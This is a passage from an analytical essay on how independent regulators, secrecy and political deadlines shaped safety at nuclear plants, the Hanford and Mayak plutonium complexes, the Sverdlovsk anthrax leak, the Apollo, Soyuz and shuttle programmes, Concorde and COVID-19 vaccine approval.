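Critics of slow licensing reply that it keeps cleaner power off the grid. Suppose that a reactor would generate 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and that a coal plant running in its place causes 10 deaths from air pollution per billion kilowatt-hours. A five-year delay would cause 400 deaths. Suppose also that without the longer review, the reactor would have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people, or 40 expected deaths over 40 years. Even if the review removed the whole risk, the delay would cause ten times as many deaths as the review prevented. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the delay would save lives overall only if the replacement power caused fewer than one death per billion kilowatt-hours.

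This is a strong argument against delay but a weaker one against independent inspection, because a regulator can be independent and quick if it has enough staff and companies keep submitting the same design. Benson found that some reactors with standard designs needed fewer amendments to their safety reports, though there were too few of these reactors to draw a firm conclusion. Weak inspection can also keep clean power off the grid. Japan had 54 reactors when the tsunami struck, and by July 2018 only nine had met the stricter standards that followed.

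### A strong operator, regulator and public

Japan had an advanced nuclear industry, an experienced regulator and visits from foreign reviewers, but these did not prevent the Fukushima accident in 2011. The IAEA's advisers responded in 2017 with *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (INSAG-27). It applies to institutions the engineering principle that a reactor should have several barriers, so that a single failure doesn't release radiation. The operator is the first barrier and has the main responsibility for safety. The regulator checks the operator, and the public, including workers, neighbours, journalists and members of parliament, questions both. Each group should be independent of the others but open to their challenges.

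Suppose each of the three overlooks a given fault 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it once in a thousand cases. But if they share a false belief, they tend to miss the same faults, and the chance that all three miss one could approach one in ten. In Japan, operators, officials and much of the public assumed that the plants were already safe enough, so adding more people who shared that assumption would have achieved little.

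The public may help keep reactors safe mostly by making experts look again at a design, even though most people can't judge one themselves. Benson cites a 1979 study by Linda Cohen of objections that outsiders raised at American hearings on construction permits. Officials rejected or set aside 89 of the 103 objections on matters of substance. Yet when outsiders objected that a plant might not prevent or contain accidents, the review took 11 months longer on average. Cohen concluded that the delays came mainly from the regulator's own uncertainty about safety rather than legal manoeuvres. Outsiders could prompt this scrutiny only because the hearings were open. The approach in INSAG-27 likewise relies on governments to guarantee freedom of information. The Soviet Union had no equivalent to the open hearings or the guarantee.

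### How much the four cases can show

France's clean record since 2006 is weak evidence. It has run about 57 reactors for 20 years, or roughly 1,140 reactor-years. Even if each reactor had an alarmingly high 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year, there would be a 32% chance of no major accident in that time. France is better evidence that a regulator can stop a state-owned developer, which Wilson and Rachal had doubted. In 2017, the French nuclear safety authority ordered EDF, the state-controlled electricity company, to shut down all four reactors at Tricastin until it had strengthened a canal embankment that an earthquake could have breached.

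The table also depends on how one dates Three Mile Island. Dating it by the start of construction would put all three accidents in the column without an independent regulator. That would be weaker evidence than it appears, because few countries had an independent nuclear regulator at the time, so most accidents would have fallen in that column whatever their cause.

Differences in design explain part of the contrast between Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. The American reactor had a strong containment building and lacked the control-rod flaw of the Soviet RBMK. But regulators help determine which designs a country builds, and a stronger Soviet inspectorate might have refused the RBMK, so treating design as an entirely separate cause would understate the effect of inspection. However, Muellner attributes the Soviet errors to a reactor that was too complex for the knowledge of the time, and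 thinks the same could happen with other designs in other countries. An independent inspector might therefore have missed the errors too.

Countries also differ in their natural hazards, so a regulator as weak as Japan's might have overseen decades without an accident in a country that has no tsunamis. Operators under the same regulator differ too. The Onagawa plant, owned by another private Japanese company, was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, but it survived, largely because the company had built it almost 15 metres above the sea.

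Competition hardly varies between the four cases. Soviet ministries had no rivals at home, EDF dominated its market, and the utilities that owned Fukushima and Three Mile Island faced little competition for customers. The accidents show that developers can neglect known dangers even when they face little market pressure, but not how much worse they would behave under more of it. The later sale of American reactors to companies that faced competition is better evidence on that question.

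## Secrecy: plutonium production and the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

After Chernobyl and Fukushima, investigators could eventually find out who had known about the danger, but weapons plants rarely face that kind of inquiry. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built a large complex to make plutonium for nuclear bombs. Both were government-funded and had no need to win customers, so market competition cannot explain how they treated their workers and neighbours. The two countries had very different political systems, but for about forty years both governments hid what the plants were releasing.

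Outsiders can normally help reduce the harm from a dangerous plant. Neighbours who fall ill can complain or move away. Scientists can measure the contamination and publish results that newspapers can report and injured people can use in court. Managers of similar plants can read about an accident and check their own equipment. All of this depends on information that secrecy withholds. Villagers who don't know that their river is radioactive keep drinking from it. Scientists either lack the security clearance to see the data or have clearance and cannot publish. Victims cannot sue over injuries that nobody has traced to the plant, and higher fines for pollution don't help if the regulator doesn't know about the releases.

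Each of these steps depends on the one before, so the effects of secrecy multiply. Suppose that each year there is a 50% chance that victims recognise the harm, a 50% chance that scientists then trace it to the plant, and a 50% chance that a court or newspaper then forces a change. The chance of correction is one in eight a year, and the danger lasts eight years on average. If secrecy lowers each chance to 20%, the yearly chance of correction falls to 1 in 125, and the average wait rises to 125 years. The numbers are invented, and the calculation exaggerates the wait because victims who have recognised a danger don't forget it the next year, but it illustrates how moderate obstacles at each step can combine to cause a very long delay.

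Secrecy about pollution also had a military purpose. An enemy who can measure a plant's radioactive emissions can estimate how much plutonium it makes, so a government that wanted to hide its plutonium output had a reason to hide its pollution too.

### Hanford and Mayak

The American plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, started up in 1944, and its Soviet counterpart, Mayak, in the southern Urals, followed in 1948. The historian Kate Brown compares them in *Plutopia* (2013), named after the comfortable towns that housed their workers. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Brown says that Hanford's town, Richland, had no elections and no private property. The federal government owned it, and its contractors, DuPont and later General Electric, chose which shops could open. Mayak's town, Ozersk, had a fence, guards and passes. Its residents earned about 30% more than other workers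 in the area, and their shops were as well stocked as those of the Moscow leadership.

Brown found only one whistleblower at Mayak in four decades, a KGB officer, and none at Hanford until the 1980s. Fear of punishment only partly explains this, because residents also had a lot to lose. According to the Wilson Center's *Plutopia*, a summary of a talk by Brown, Ozersk residents voted to keep their fences even after the Soviet Union collapsed. Hamblin (2014), in *Plutonium Towns in the Cold War*, notes that Richland treated its whistleblowers as "moles", and finds it hard to tell from Brown's book how much officials deceived residents and how much residents preferred not to ask.

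Most of the contamination came from normal operation. Used reactor fuel contains iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Plant managers were supposed to let the fuel cool for 90 days before extracting the plutonium. Fuel processed after 18 days has gone through nine fewer halvings, so it contains 512 times as much iodine-131. Hanford shortened the cooling time under wartime pressure in 1944, and Mayak processed such "green" fuel for years. In 1949 Hanford's operators processed green fuel again in an experiment called the Green Run, to see how well they could track the radioactive material as it spread across eastern Washington.

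Columbia Riverkeeper (2026), an environmental group, reports that Hanford released about 725,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1957. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.) The accident at Three Mile Island, the country's most famous reactor accident, released between 15 and 24 curies. Hanford therefore released at least 30,000 times as much, mostly through routine work.

Mayak's neighbours fared worse. From 1949 to 1951, the plant dumped most of its liquid waste into the Techa, a small, slow river. About 28,000 people downstream used the river for drinking, washing and watering their farms, and nobody told them about the waste. In Metlino, a village of 1,200 people seven kilometres from the discharge point, the average radiation dose was about ten times what a person normally receives from natural sources in a lifetime. The government did not begin moving people away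 until 1953.

Mayak later kept some of its waste in cooled steel tanks. On 29 September 1957 the cooling failed in one tank, which overheated and exploded, releasing about 20 million curies. Most fell close to the tank, but roughly a tenth rose into the air and contaminated 23,000 square kilometres. The government evacuated about 10,000 people, some of them only two years later, and kept the accident secret. It became known as the Kyshtym disaster, after a nearby town, because Ozersk wasn't on any map. Brown calls it a nuclear explosion, whereas Russian officials say it was chemical. Hamblin questions Brown's confidence on this point and adds that a chemical explosion would have spread the waste just as disastrously.

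Soldiers and prisoners did the cleanup, so the plant could claim a good safety record for its own staff. The secrecy also kept other plants from learning from the accident. Hanford stored the same kind of waste in 177 underground tanks, and its engineers could have used a report on why a Soviet tank had exploded.

The two plants did compete, though for military advantage instead of customers. Brown told the Wilson Center that whenever one plant faced budget cuts, a breakthrough at the other revived its funding. In Northwest News Network's *Twin Atomic Cities* (2013), she says that Soviet managers knew roughly how Hanford was handling its waste, and thought that if the Americans were cutting corners, they had to do the same to keep up. The race models predict this behaviour, though here there was no private developer on the Soviet side. So despite the secrecy, each side learned enough about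 the other to feel hurried, but not enough to learn from the other's accidents.

### What the release totals hide

*Plutopia* estimates that each plant released at least 200 million curies, which Physics World describes as twice the release from Chernobyl. In the Carnegie Council interview, Brown puts the figure at 350 million each. Neither estimate shows that the plants were equally dirty, because a curie measures only how fast a material is decaying at a given moment. It doesn't measure how long the radioactivity will last or whether anyone will absorb it.

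Hanford put about 110 million curies into the Columbia River, mostly as short-lived material in the reactors' cooling water. Sodium-24, which is typical of this material, has a half-life of 15 hours, so less than a thousandth of it remains after a week. Mayak put about 120 million curies of liquid waste into Lake Karachay, much of it caesium-137 and strontium-90, which have half-lives of about 30 years and take three centuries to decline as much. Mayak released roughly a hundred times as much of this kind of waste as Hanford, whose operators poured about 700,000 curies into the ground in the 1940s and 1950s and whose tanks had leaked another 500,000 by the late 1980s.

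Short-lived material can still do harm. Iodine-131 passes from grass to children through cows' milk within days, well before it decays. But the Columbia is a large, fast river that diluted the waste released into it, and Hanford kept most of its long-lived waste in tanks. The similar totals support Brown's argument that both governments polluted on purpose and in secret, although they don't show that the damage was equal.

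### How much radiation the workers received

Mayak's workers received external doses averaging about 200 milligrays a year or more until 1953, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* (Deltour, Tretyakov and colleagues, 2015). For gamma rays, a gray is about the same as a sievert, the unit used in safety limits, so this is about ten times the yearly limit of 20 millisieverts that international guidelines now recommend. *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers* gives an average of 300 millisieverts for 1951.

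Zhang, Preston and colleagues (2017), in *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, say Mayak's external doses were substantially larger than Hanford's but don't give a ratio. Collective doses, the sum of all workers' doses, allow a rough comparison with the American programme as a whole. Vasilenko, Gorelov and colleagues (2007), in *Mayak Worker Dosimetry Study Project 2.4*, followed 18,831 people who worked at Mayak's three main plants. Their figures add up to about 10,900 person-grays, an average of 0.58 grays per worker. *Doses to workers in the United States nuclear weapons program* estimates 1,720 person-sieverts for the American programme from 1940 to 1960, with a workforce of several hundred thousand. If the workforce was 300,000, the average dose was about 0.006 sieverts, roughly a hundredth of the Mayak average.

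This probably overstates the gap with Hanford, because many of the Americans worked far from any reactor. *The Hanford Study* (Gilbert 1984) based most of its cancer estimates on 13,632 monitored men. If those men had received the whole American dose, they would have averaged 0.13 sieverts, and Mayak's average would still be more than four times higher. The Mayak total includes some doses from after 1960, but annual doses had fallen sharply by then. The real ratio is therefore probably between four and a hundred.

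Both records leave people out. Brown says neither plant monitored the temporary workers who did much of the dirtiest work. This is doubtful for Hanford, since a document from the CDC, the American public-health agency, indicates that the plant routinely gave a dosimeter to everyone who entered a controlled radiation area. But dosimeters measure only external radiation, and workers could also inhale or swallow radioactive material. CDC's *SEC Petition Evaluation Report* (2007) proposed a special class of Hanford employees who had worked around thorium between 1946 and 1959, including people who "should have been monitored".

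Low death rates among former Mayak workers don't show that the plants were safe in their early years. Deltour and colleagues found that between 1998 and 2010, men who had worked at the main plants died at about two-thirds of the national rate. Someone who started at 20 in 1948 would have been 70 by 1998, so the figures mostly reflect later, safer times. The plants also hired healthy people and housed them well. About a third of the workforce left the city in the 1950s, some because managers removed them due to the working conditions, and the city's figures exclude later deaths among those who left.

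### Why Mayak's workers received more

Vasilenko and colleagues attribute the early doses to new, poorly understood processes, ignorance of the health effects, and a shortage of resources. Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because Mayak monitored its workers' doses from the start, and Gilbert reports that Hanford deliberately limited its workers' exposure even though it had opened four years before Mayak.

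Starting later made the Soviet designers hurry, because only the United States had the bomb until August 1949. But Hanford's designers had also hurried, during the Second World War. The later start could have let the Soviet designers copy Hanford's precautions as well as its closed town.

Poverty mattered more. The war had wrecked much of Soviet industry, and Mayak's workers had no personal breathing protection until about 1958, by which time the years of heaviest plutonium inhalation had passed. But the government could stock Ozersk's shops to the same standard as the leadership's, so it could presumably have afforded more masks. Hamblin points out that both governments spent more on the towns' comforts than on protecting people's health.

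Britain helps to separate these explanations. It was also short of money and in a hurry when it built a plutonium plant at Windscale, later called Sellafield, after Mayak started up. Workers there accumulated an average external dose of 0.07 sieverts, compared with 0.52 at Mayak. Windscale, like Hanford, belonged to a democratic state, so the lower dose suggests that the political system had some effect. However, British industry was more advanced, so the comparison doesn't rule out poverty as a cause of the higher doses at Mayak.

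Political institutions also do not easily explain why Mayak became much safer for its workers, since the Soviet system stayed the same. *Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers* reports an average cumulative external dose of 810 milligrays for a group that includes the radiochemical workers hired between 1948 and 1953, and 77 milligrays for people who joined the radiochemical and plutonium plants from 1964 onwards. Mayak's managers could read the dosimeters, and they lost trained staff when doses were too high. They had no comparable reason to protect the villagers on the Techa, whose illnesses did not affect the plant. Secrecy was less of an obstacle to improving safety when the people in charge could see the harm and were affected by it themselves.

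### The missing filter at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military research site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours and blew spores over a ceramics factory and the surrounding district. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses estimated about 105 deaths, and the true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

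Staff had already complained about spores in the air, clogged filters and neglected maintenance. An outside inspector might have acted on these complaints, but the site's work violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, so the government could not admit there was anything to inspect. Senior officers at the site learned of the leak, but nobody informed the city's officials or even the defence ministry in Moscow.

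Some people probably died because of this silence. The victims fell ill about ten days after exposure on average, and some only after 43 days. Antibiotics can prevent anthrax if people take them before symptoms appear, so an immediate warning would have given doctors time to protect many of those who had breathed in spores. Instead, officials blamed contaminated meat from illegal market stalls, falsified medical records and had stray dogs killed.

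The story about the meat was believable because anthrax mainly infects livestock, and animals had died up to 60 kilometres away. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist who advised the CIA on the outbreak, at first thought it plausible. But people who eat infected meat get anthrax of the gut, and autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled it. Two local pathologists had hidden their notes and tissue samples from the authorities. In 1992 Meselson led a team that went to the city and mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound, and animals had died further along the same line, whereas bad meat would have scattered the cases around the city.

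Civilian laboratories conceal accidents too. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents, only three of which had been found by an earlier review of the medical literature. Researchers fear blame, and their institutions fear losing money. Most of the incidents are American, but Manheim and Lewis think records from other countries are probably even less complete. Military secrecy makes concealment easier, since an official who wants to avoid embarrassment can claim to be protecting the country.

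### How the secrets came out

American scientists were arguing publicly about Hanford's safety well before the government disclosed the plant's radioactive releases. In 1977 Thomas Mancuso, Alice Stewart and George Kneale claimed that Hanford workers faced a far higher risk of cancer than official estimates implied. Gilbert, whose laboratory worked for the Department of Energy, found a significant link to radiation for only one of 17 types of cancer, and that link depended on three deaths. Gilbert's criticisms of their methods look strong. Still, people outside the government could study the data and publish a rival estimate, and claimants used one in compensation hearings.

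This freedom had limits. Brown asked a former acting director of the National Cancer Institute why the institute had not studied radiation and cancer during the Cold War, and was told the question would have been "political". Soviet doctors, by contrast, examined the Techa villagers every year and eventually followed four generations of them. The villagers received more medical attention than Hanford's neighbours but had less chance of finding out its purpose. The doctors could study the radiation's effects because the state controlled who learned the results.

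In 1984 a federal court ruled against the Department of Energy over mercury pollution at Oak Ridge, another weapons site, which helped open the American complex to outside scrutiny. Two years later, after pressure from residents and journalists, the department released thousands of pages of Hanford documents that revealed the iodine releases. The CDC then paid for a study of thyroid disease among people who had lived nearby. The study found no link between the disease and their estimated doses, so how much the iodine harmed the public remains uncertain.

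Mayak's record came out mainly through glasnost. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet scientist, had published a book in 1979 about the Kyshtym explosion, but the government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time of the leak.

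The disclosures came 42 years after the plant opened at Hanford and 41 years after at Mayak. The United States had elections and a free press throughout Hanford's history, but they did little for the plant's neighbours while the records stayed classified. Democracy made a clearer difference to accidents that outsiders could detect. Less than two weeks after the Kyshtym explosion, a reactor at Windscale caught fire. British officials banned the sale of milk from nearby farms within days, so the public quickly learned of the accident, although the prime minister suppressed the full report of the inquiry.

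As of 2000, the United States planned to spend $147 billion cleaning up its weapons sites by 2070, while Russia planned to spend $3.6 billion over the next 30 years on much worse contamination. Russia was far poorer, so the gap doesn't reflect political will alone. But Americans had obtained the Hanford records through a court ruling and public pressure, under the same constitution that had allowed the secrecy, while people living along the Techa River had to wait for a Soviet leader who was willing to tell them.

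## Political deadlines: space flight, supersonic airliners and pandemic vaccines

A government can make its engineers hurry by announcing a deadline. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy gave NASA, the American space agency, the goal of landing on the Moon before the end of the decade, and Soviet leaders liked rockets to fly in time for political anniversaries. A deadline affects safety much as a competitor does in the race models, since a project that slows down misses the date just as a developer that slows down loses the prize to a rival. The engineer who asked for the delay then gets the blame, and can rarely show that it prevented anything.

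When a deadline is fixed, delays cut into testing most, because it comes last. Suppose a project has 24 months, with 18 for building and 6 for testing. If building overruns by 20%, or 3.6 months, and leaders won't move the date, the engineers lose 60% of their testing time and have only 2.4 months left.

### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

On 27 January 1967, three astronauts were rehearsing a countdown on the launch pad when a fire, probably electrical, started in their Apollo spacecraft. The cabin contained pure oxygen, in which even supposedly flame-proof materials burn. The inward-opening hatch took at least 90 seconds to open, and the fire raised the cabin pressure until nobody inside could have moved it. The three men, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee, died from the toxic smoke.

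American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* describes a 1964 article by Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American Aviation, the company that built the spacecraft. Hendel warned that pure oxygen was a fire hazard, especially on the launch pad. He was discussing oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch, but the test used 16.7. Oxygen fires had also broken out at three other American facilities since 1964.

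Managers knew that North American was struggling. In December 1965 Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, sent the company a harsh review of its delays and costs. According to NASA's *Phillips Report*, the agency's head apparently didn't know the review existed. When the spacecraft arrived at the launch site, 113 significant engineering changes were unfinished, and 623 more orders followed. Staff received 209 pages of revised procedures the evening before the test. A North American inspector, Thomas Baron, complained about poor workmanship and lost his job three weeks before the fire. The company's head of quality control agreed that most of the faults were real, but *American Spacecraft* concludes that none was serious enough to cause a disaster.

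Haste explains only part of this accident, because more time would not have helped people who had stopped thinking about fire. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* criticised the organisers for not recognising that the test was hazardous. The rocket contained no fuel, so no fire or medical teams stood by. A NASA engineer told Time that this was "our blind spot". The spacecraft had already run for longer in a test chamber.

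The deadline mattered more for Soyuz 1, which flew three months later. The Soviet Union had not launched a crew for two years, while NASA had flown ten Gemini missions. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* describes three uncrewed tests of the new Soyuz. One spacecraft was destroyed during its return, another exploded on the launch pad, and the third came back with a hole in its heat shield and sank in a lake. Most of the designers still recommended a crewed flight. May Day and the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution were approaching, and another uncrewed test would have done little to celebrate them. At least three officials objected at various meetings, but the majority outvoted them. In March the general in charge of cosmonaut training told Warsaw Radio that haste had killed the Apollo crew and that the Soviets were in no such hurry.

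Vladimir Komarov took off on 23 April. A solar panel failed to open, and he returned the next day. His main parachute jammed, the reserve became tangled, and he died when the capsule hit the ground. Investigators concluded that air pressure inside the capsule had squeezed the main parachute's container. The third test flight could have exposed this fault, but the hole in its heat shield had let the pressure equalise.

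None of the objectors had thought of the parachute, but they were still right to want another test flight. That flight might have revealed nothing, since the parachute had passed at least four drop tests. The chief designer, Vasilii Mishin, later denied that deadlines had led to mistakes, arguing that no supervisor would have approved a system he doubted. But supervisors can honestly vouch for their own systems before the whole spacecraft has flown successfully.

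Both countries then paused crewed flights to fix their spacecraft. NASA fitted a hatch that opened outwards, removed flammable materials and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. Soviet engineers redesigned the parachute container and flew several more uncrewed tests. Each country launched its next crew in October 1968.

The two countries differed more in what they published. NASA released a 3,000-page report within eleven weeks. Several members of the board that wrote it worked for NASA, so it was useful that a Senate committee held its own inquiry. In the Soviet Union, some engineers privately blamed factory workers for leaving the inside of the parachute containers rough and sticky. The Space Review notes that this explanation stayed unofficial, and the parachute's chief designer lost his job. An open inquiry could have tested whether the factory work or the parachute's design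 was at fault.

### A secret explosion and two public inquiries

Far more people had died in an earlier Soviet rush to meet a deadline. According to Amusing Planet's *Nedelin Catastrophe* (2023), engineers in October 1960 were rushing to launch the R-16, a new long-range missile, before the anniversary of the revolution. On 23 October a fault flooded its fuel lines with corrosive propellant, so they had to launch soon or rebuild it. Today I Found Out's *Catastrophe* reports that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who was in charge, ordered technicians to repair the missile without draining it. The next day an engine fired on the pad. Estimates of the dead range from about 70 to more than 120.

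Nedelin was sitting near the missile and died too. He faced the same danger as his technicians, so externalities can't explain his decision. He wanted to meet the deadline, and nobody at the site could overrule him.

The Soviet government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* says that the Soviet press first described the explosion that killed him in 1989. Officials also hid the death of Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut who was fatally burned in an oxygen-rich test chamber in 1961. NASA could have learned from that fire before the Apollo 1 fire, although it had not learned enough from earlier fires in the United States.

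American officials investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger much more openly. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its boosters, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven crew members. A presidential commission, known as the Rogers Commission, took sworn evidence about the night before. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-ring seals. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). One NASA manager said he was "appalled" by this advice, and another complained that NASA would have to wait until April. Thiokol's managers broke off to confer. The most senior told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to put on his "management hat", and the company withdrew its objection.

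Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to prove that its boosters were ready. That evening its engineers felt they had to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. Suppose engineers can say only that the chance of disaster is between 1% and 30%. If they must show that the launch is safe, the shuttle stays on the ground because they can't rule out 30%, but on the same evidence it flies if they must show that the launch is dangerous, because they can't rule out 1%.

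The Presidential Commission found no outside pressure on the decision to launch Challenger, but a great deal of pressure from the flight schedule. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and planned 15 for 1986 and 24 a year by 1990. To prepare Challenger, workers took 45 parts from other shuttles. Some of the pressure was commercial, since NASA launched satellites for paying customers. A congressional committee admitted that Congress and the administration had added to the pressure by expecting NASA to keep reliable schedules at internationally competitive prices. The government had thus put market pressure on its own agency by telling it to compete. President Reagan then ended NASA's business of launching private satellites.

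By 2003 NASA no longer had commercial customers or a Soviet rival, so the loss of the shuttle Columbia that year comes closest to showing how a deadline alone affects safety. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) explains that the International Space Station was late and over budget. To regain the trust of the White House and Congress, NASA aimed to launch the last main American section on 19 February 2004. Meeting that date came to require ten shuttle flights in under 16 months, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it.

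Meanwhile, insulating foam kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off one spot on about 10% of flights. When a piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers asked for an analysis but didn't require it before the next launch, and then let it slip until after Columbia's launch. In January 2003 foam struck Columbia's wing. Managers declined to request pictures of the damage, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. Senior managers denied that there had been undue pressure to meet the date, but the workforce said there had, and the board believed them.

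The Rogers Commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA. The agency created the office without that authority, and each space-flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. The commission's public report led NASA to fix the faulty joint, but the commission then disbanded. When the schedule tightened again, nobody outside the programme could delay a launch.

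The Challenger inquiry may still have made the shuttle safer. The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster, and it flew safely 87 times between the Challenger and Columbia disasters. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 25, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would have been about 3%. But one accident is a poor basis for estimating the original risk. If the risk was 1 in 60 throughout, the chance of such a run was 23%. The space station section that had to fly in February 2004 went up in October 2007, and the delay did not end the station program.

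### Who could stop a supersonic airliner

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in November 1962, and the American and Soviet governments started rival projects the following year. All three projects relied on public money, but they differed in who could stop them.

The Soviet Tu-144 first flew on the last day of 1968, two months before Concorde. A Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973, killing 14 people. The state airline, Aeroflot, began carrying passengers in the aircraft on 1 November 1977, six days before the revolution's sixtieth anniversary. In May 1978 a newer version crashed during a test, killing two of the crew, and Aeroflot ended the service within days, after 55 passenger flights. Soviet officials could therefore withdraw an unreliable aircraft, but they did so only after it had carried passengers.

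The US Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in March 1971, before a prototype had flown, although President Nixon supported it. The deciding Senate vote was 51 to 46. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic booms, the noise around airports and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Congress did not decide that the aircraft would be dangerous to fly in. The vote followed a public debate open to scientists and campaigners, a kind of debate that was not possible in the Soviet Union.

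British ministers wanted to cancel Concorde in 1964, but the treaty with France had no exit clause and they feared a lawsuit. The two governments never recovered what they spent on development, although British Airways later made an operating profit from the aircraft. The governments' commitment to pay for Concorde did not oblige anyone to certify it, and they were much more patient about safety. Concorde flew over 5,000 hours of tests before the two countries' aviation authorities certified it in 1975. After a crash near Paris killed 113 people in 2000, the authorities withdrew its certificate until engineers had modified the tyres and fuel tanks. They could have acted sooner, because burst tyres had punctured Concorde's tanks several times before.

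### Paying for vaccines before anyone approved them

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, deliberately made the same separation. President Trump's administration launched it in May 2020 and pledged more than $10 billion to half a dozen drugmakers, according to BioPharma Dive. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the companies saved time by overlapping the phases of their trials and beginning large-scale production before the results were in.

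Suppose a vaccine trial and the production of a stockpile each take six months, and the stockpile costs $1 billion. Running them at the same time cuts the total from a year to six months, but if the vaccine has a 50% chance of failing, the government would waste $500 million on average. Taxpayers bear that risk rather than patients, because nobody outside the trial gets a dose until the trial succeeds.

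The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, decided whether the vaccines were safe and effective enough to use. It wanted each trial to follow at least half of its participants for two months after their last dose. Krause and Gruber (2020), two senior vaccine officials at the agency, argued in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that public confidence would depend on rigorous criteria of this kind. The rule made authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November very unlikely, and PharmTech (2020) reports that opposition from the administration delayed the rule for several weeks. On 6 October the FDA included the standard in papers for a public meeting of its outside advisers, and issued the formal guidance hours later. Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020) quotes Trump's response: "Just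 another political hit job!" Some of the outside advisers thought two months was too short, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccines*.

On 11 August 2020 President Putin announced that Russia's health ministry had registered the Sputnik V vaccine without waiting for a large trial. Researchers had tested it on 76 people. The institute that developed the vaccine belonged to the same ministry. An association of companies that run clinical trials had asked the ministry to delay registration.

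| | Sputnik V | Pfizer–BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large trial began | September 2020 | July 2020 | July 2020 |
| First government clearance at home | 11 August 2020 | 11 December 2020 (US) | 18 December 2020 |
| Trial participants before clearance | 76 | about 43,500 | about 30,400 |
| Efficacy in the large trial | 92% | 95% | 94% |

The size of a trial limits which risks a regulator can rule out. If none of n vaccinated people suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that level there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases. For 76 vaccinated people, this upper limit is about 4%. About half of the participants in Pfizer's trial received the vaccine, so the limit there is roughly 1 in 7,200.

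Sputnik V apparently worked, though outside scientists questioned the data from its trial of about 22,000 people. Registering it early gained Russia very little time. Manufacturers struggled to produce the vaccine, and mass vaccination began in December 2020, the same month as in the United States. By mid-2021 fewer than one in five Russians had received a dose, compared with more than half of Americans. Many Russians distrusted their government for other reasons, so the early registration may explain only some of this gap.

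### Where the separation is weak

The president can dismiss the FDA's commissioner, which makes the agency less independent than its vaccine decisions suggest. In March 2020 it authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted. PBS's *House panel says Trump staffers pressured FDA to authorize unproven COVID-19 treatment* reports that by June the agency had concluded that the drug probably didn't work and could harm the heart. President Biden's White House also set a date. In August 2021, before the FDA had finished reviewing booster doses, it announced that they would begin the week of 20 September. Krause and Gruber soon announced that they were leaving. RAPS's *GOP lawmakers prod FDA over internal scientific disputes resolution process* reports that Republicans in Congress later asked whether political pressure had compromised the agency.

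The FDA could probably reject a vaccine more easily because Warp Speed had paid for several, based on different technologies, so rejecting one would not have ended the programme. NASA had only one kind of shuttle, so a safety office that grounded it would have stopped all American crewed flights. Having several competing developers may therefore make it easier for a regulator to reject a product, at least when the government covers the developers' losses.

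Even a large trial will usually miss very rare harms. If a harm affects one person in a million, a trial that vaccinates 20,000 people has only about a 2% chance of including a case. Regulators therefore also need the power to stop a product already in use. In April 2021 American officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six of nearly seven million recipients developed an unusual kind of blood clot.

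Waiting for more evidence can also do harm. COVID-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day in December 2020, so a regulator that demanded another six months of data could have done far more harm than the vaccines. Giving the decision to a separate body doesn't determine how much proof that body should require.

Researchers could test a vaccine on tens of thousands of people within months, and a bad result would have harmed relatively few of them. Many technologies don't allow such trials. By the same 3/n rule, NASA would have needed 300 shuttle flights without a loss to show that the risk of losing a shuttle was below 1 in 100 per flight. At nine flights a year, that would have taken 33 years. When a machine can't be tested that many times, an inspector has to rely on engineers' judgement, as NASA did the night before Challenger's launch. The outcome can then depend on whether the engineers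 have to prove that the machine is safe or that it is unsafe.

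## Arrangements that are neither market nor state

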